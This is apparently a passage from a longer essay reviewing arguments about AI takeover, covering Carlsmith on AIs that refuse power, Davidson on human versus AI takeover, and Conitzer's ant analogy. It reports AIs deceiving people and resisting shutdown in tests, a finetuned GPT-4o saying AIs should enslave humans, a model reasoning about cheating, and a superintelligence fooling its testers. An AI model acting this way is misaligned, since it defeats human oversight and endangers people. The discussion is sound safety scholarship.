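Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of alien motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives would take over and create a future worthless to humans. Carlsmith responded in a 2025 essay, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He agrees that the motives may be strange but disputes that they would inevitably lead to catastrophe.

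An AI that remade the universe to suit its own values might have to share human values almost exactly for the result to be good. Carlsmith wants developers to aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Such an AI could differ from humans in harmless ways, as an image classifier can. Adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifier, yet it may sort ordinary photographs well, including many unlike those it was trained on.

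He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. Schmonesty matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie when it matters.

Suppose schmonesty and honesty disagree in one decision in a thousand, or about a thousand times in a million decisions. If one disagreement in ten thousand can cause a disaster, and they fall at random, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent. But the disagreements may not fall at random. An AI never gets a real opportunity to seize the world during training, so that is the kind of unfamiliar case where schmonesty and honesty might disagree.

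Carlsmith thinks small errors in an AI's idea of something, such as honesty, matter less when the AI uses the idea to rule out actions than when it tries to get as much of that thing as possible. A program with a slightly wrong idea of a cat may still recognise nearly every cat, but it could produce something bizarre if asked for the most cat-like image possible. Refusing to take over is more like recognising a cat. But an AI might still find a way around its idea of honesty, as the librarian might find a way around her scruples.

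This gives people a different reference class, programs that people train on some cases and use on others. Such programs have a fairly good record. But a superintelligence, unlike a photo-sorting program, might gain a great deal by fooling its testers. Carlsmith sets deception aside in this part of his argument as a separate problem. He still thinks relying on strange minds to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and would want people to move on from it quickly.

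### Whether a human would be worse

It may not be obvious that people should prefer a human takeover of the world to an AI takeover. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note and says he isn't very confident in it.

He first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than a human and try to reward only good behaviour. When he wrote, he found AI systems kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

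Davidson compares the humans and AIs who would take over the world, since the average ones wouldn't. He is more uncertain about AI values than about human ones, so even if AIs are nicer on average, the worst AIs may be worse than the worst humans. Invented scores for niceness can illustrate this, if they follow a bell curve and only those who score below −2 would seize power.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
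| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share who would seize power | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those who would | −2.4 | −3.6 |

Davidson then partly withdraws this picture, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term aims are. If the two were unrelated, the AIs that took over would still average 1 and the humans 0. They are probably partly related, because an AI takeover would mean that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, which suggests that they also did badly at teaching it good values, though perhaps not as badly.

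He makes a similar adjustment for humans. People who seize the world are likely to be unusually narcissistic, callous or manipulative. Some humans also enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A vengeful ruler might keep people alive to torment them, which would be worse than the wasted future an AI with strange aims might leave. A human without an AI's advice might also make foolish mistakes in handling threats or dangerous technology. But some people do terrible things mainly to win, and they might behave better once they had everything they wanted.

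A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that people on the forum had considered the question before and judged human takeover probably better in expectation. The commenter also points out that "might be worse" is a weaker claim than many readers took it to be.

Davidson's comparison involves a human who used AI to grab power, rather than one chosen by a careful committee. If the librarian took over, people would have to think less well of her too, but perhaps not much less, since she could have acted as easily from a desire to end malaria as from cruelty. His comparison also doesn't cover which takeover is more likely. In the invented example, an AI is about eight times as likely to seize power.

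### Language models as partly human

Davidson and Byrnes both consider current language models human-like in some ways. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and its developers then train it further to be useful. Carlsmith thinks the text gives developers an advantage that evolution lacked. Natural selection couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes, because they didn't know what genes were. A language model already has some grasp of honesty when its developers start teaching it to be honest, though it can still understand honesty without caring about it, as a swindler does.

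Jones and Bergen (2025) asked people to hold two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and say which was the person. Participants picked the language model GPT-4.5, when it was told to play a character, as the person 73 per cent of the time, but this measures only how human the model sounds.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) suggests a deeper resemblance. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the user hadn't been told about. Afterwards, it gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect largely vanished when the training examples included a request for flawed code to use in a security class. The model may have picked up from human writing the very human idea that someone who secretly sabotages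 customers is probably bad in other ways too. The resemblance is limited, though, because a human programmer who wrote 6,000 flawed programs wouldn't normally start to favour enslaving humanity.

Other behaviour is less familiar. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, and that the norms and institutions that restrain people don't restrain AI systems. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, a model considering whether to cheat filled its written reasoning with repeated words such as "illusions" and "disclaim". Carlsmith finds this creepy, and it gives him some sense of an alien mind.

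He adds that when AIs deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly seemed to be pursuing understandable goals, such as finishing a task. As of 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also complains that pessimists count each alarming incident as evidence but ignore the times AIs behaved well in new situations. Both kinds of evidence should count, but an AI's good behaviour in a chat is weak evidence about what it would do if it could take control of the company running it.

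AI models may also become less like humans. Davidson expects developers to train future models increasingly on tasks that a program can score, such as writing software. A model might then value tidy code and quick progress, and dislike a clock that shows it is running late. These drives aren't cruel, but a future built around them might contain little that people care about. He suggests instead training such a model in a virtual company, with colleagues and customers, and periodically checking that it treats them well. This would be closer to a human upbringing, though it would still depend on external rewards rather than anything like inborn sympathy.

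Whether language models belong in the human reference class therefore depends on what we are trying to predict. Their origin in human text is good evidence about how they will interpret an instruction not to deceive anyone, but much weaker evidence about what goals a later model will have after long training that rewards results.

### If ants had trained humans

People who compare humans with other species usually consider what humans would do to animals that never had any say. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer instead imagines that ants somehow managed to make humans serve their interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans. The humans in these stories are loyal, so the trouble doesn't come from bad motives.

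In one memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those tasks. The humans have never studied medicine, so when a disease kills the colonies, they keep building bridges. In another memoir, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. The ants can't conceive of an anteater farm, so they couldn't have forbidden it in advance or understood it afterwards.

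Other rules prevent this but give up much of the benefit. Humans who are only allowed to give ants information can't explain infection to them. Humans who are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest, but can't develop a medicine. If the ants declare the anthill sacred, humans might fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it and never offer the ants a life anywhere else. In the last memoir, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

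Conitzer admits the ant analogy is strained, since ants didn't create humans and couldn't have. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, one that humans could still follow with effort and help. Unlike ants, people can ask questions and learn from the answers, so the gap between them and AI might never become as wide. He is unsure, and mentions that after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.

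He suggests that if there are moral facts, people might feel safer leaving decisions to a superintelligence that could discover them. But it would also have to care about them, and the right thing might not suit humans. He wonders whether people would accept letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards if that turned out to be right.

Conitzer leaves emulations and enhanced humans out of his argument, but the story changes if one of them sits on the council. An amplified librarian would be like a council member who used to be an ant. She would remember wanting food and company and fearing things she couldn't understand, so she wouldn't have to guess at all of it from outside. A machine that had never felt anything might lack that knowledge however much neuroscience it learned. The ants would still have to trust the librarian's memories, which might be wrong after a thousand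 years as something else.
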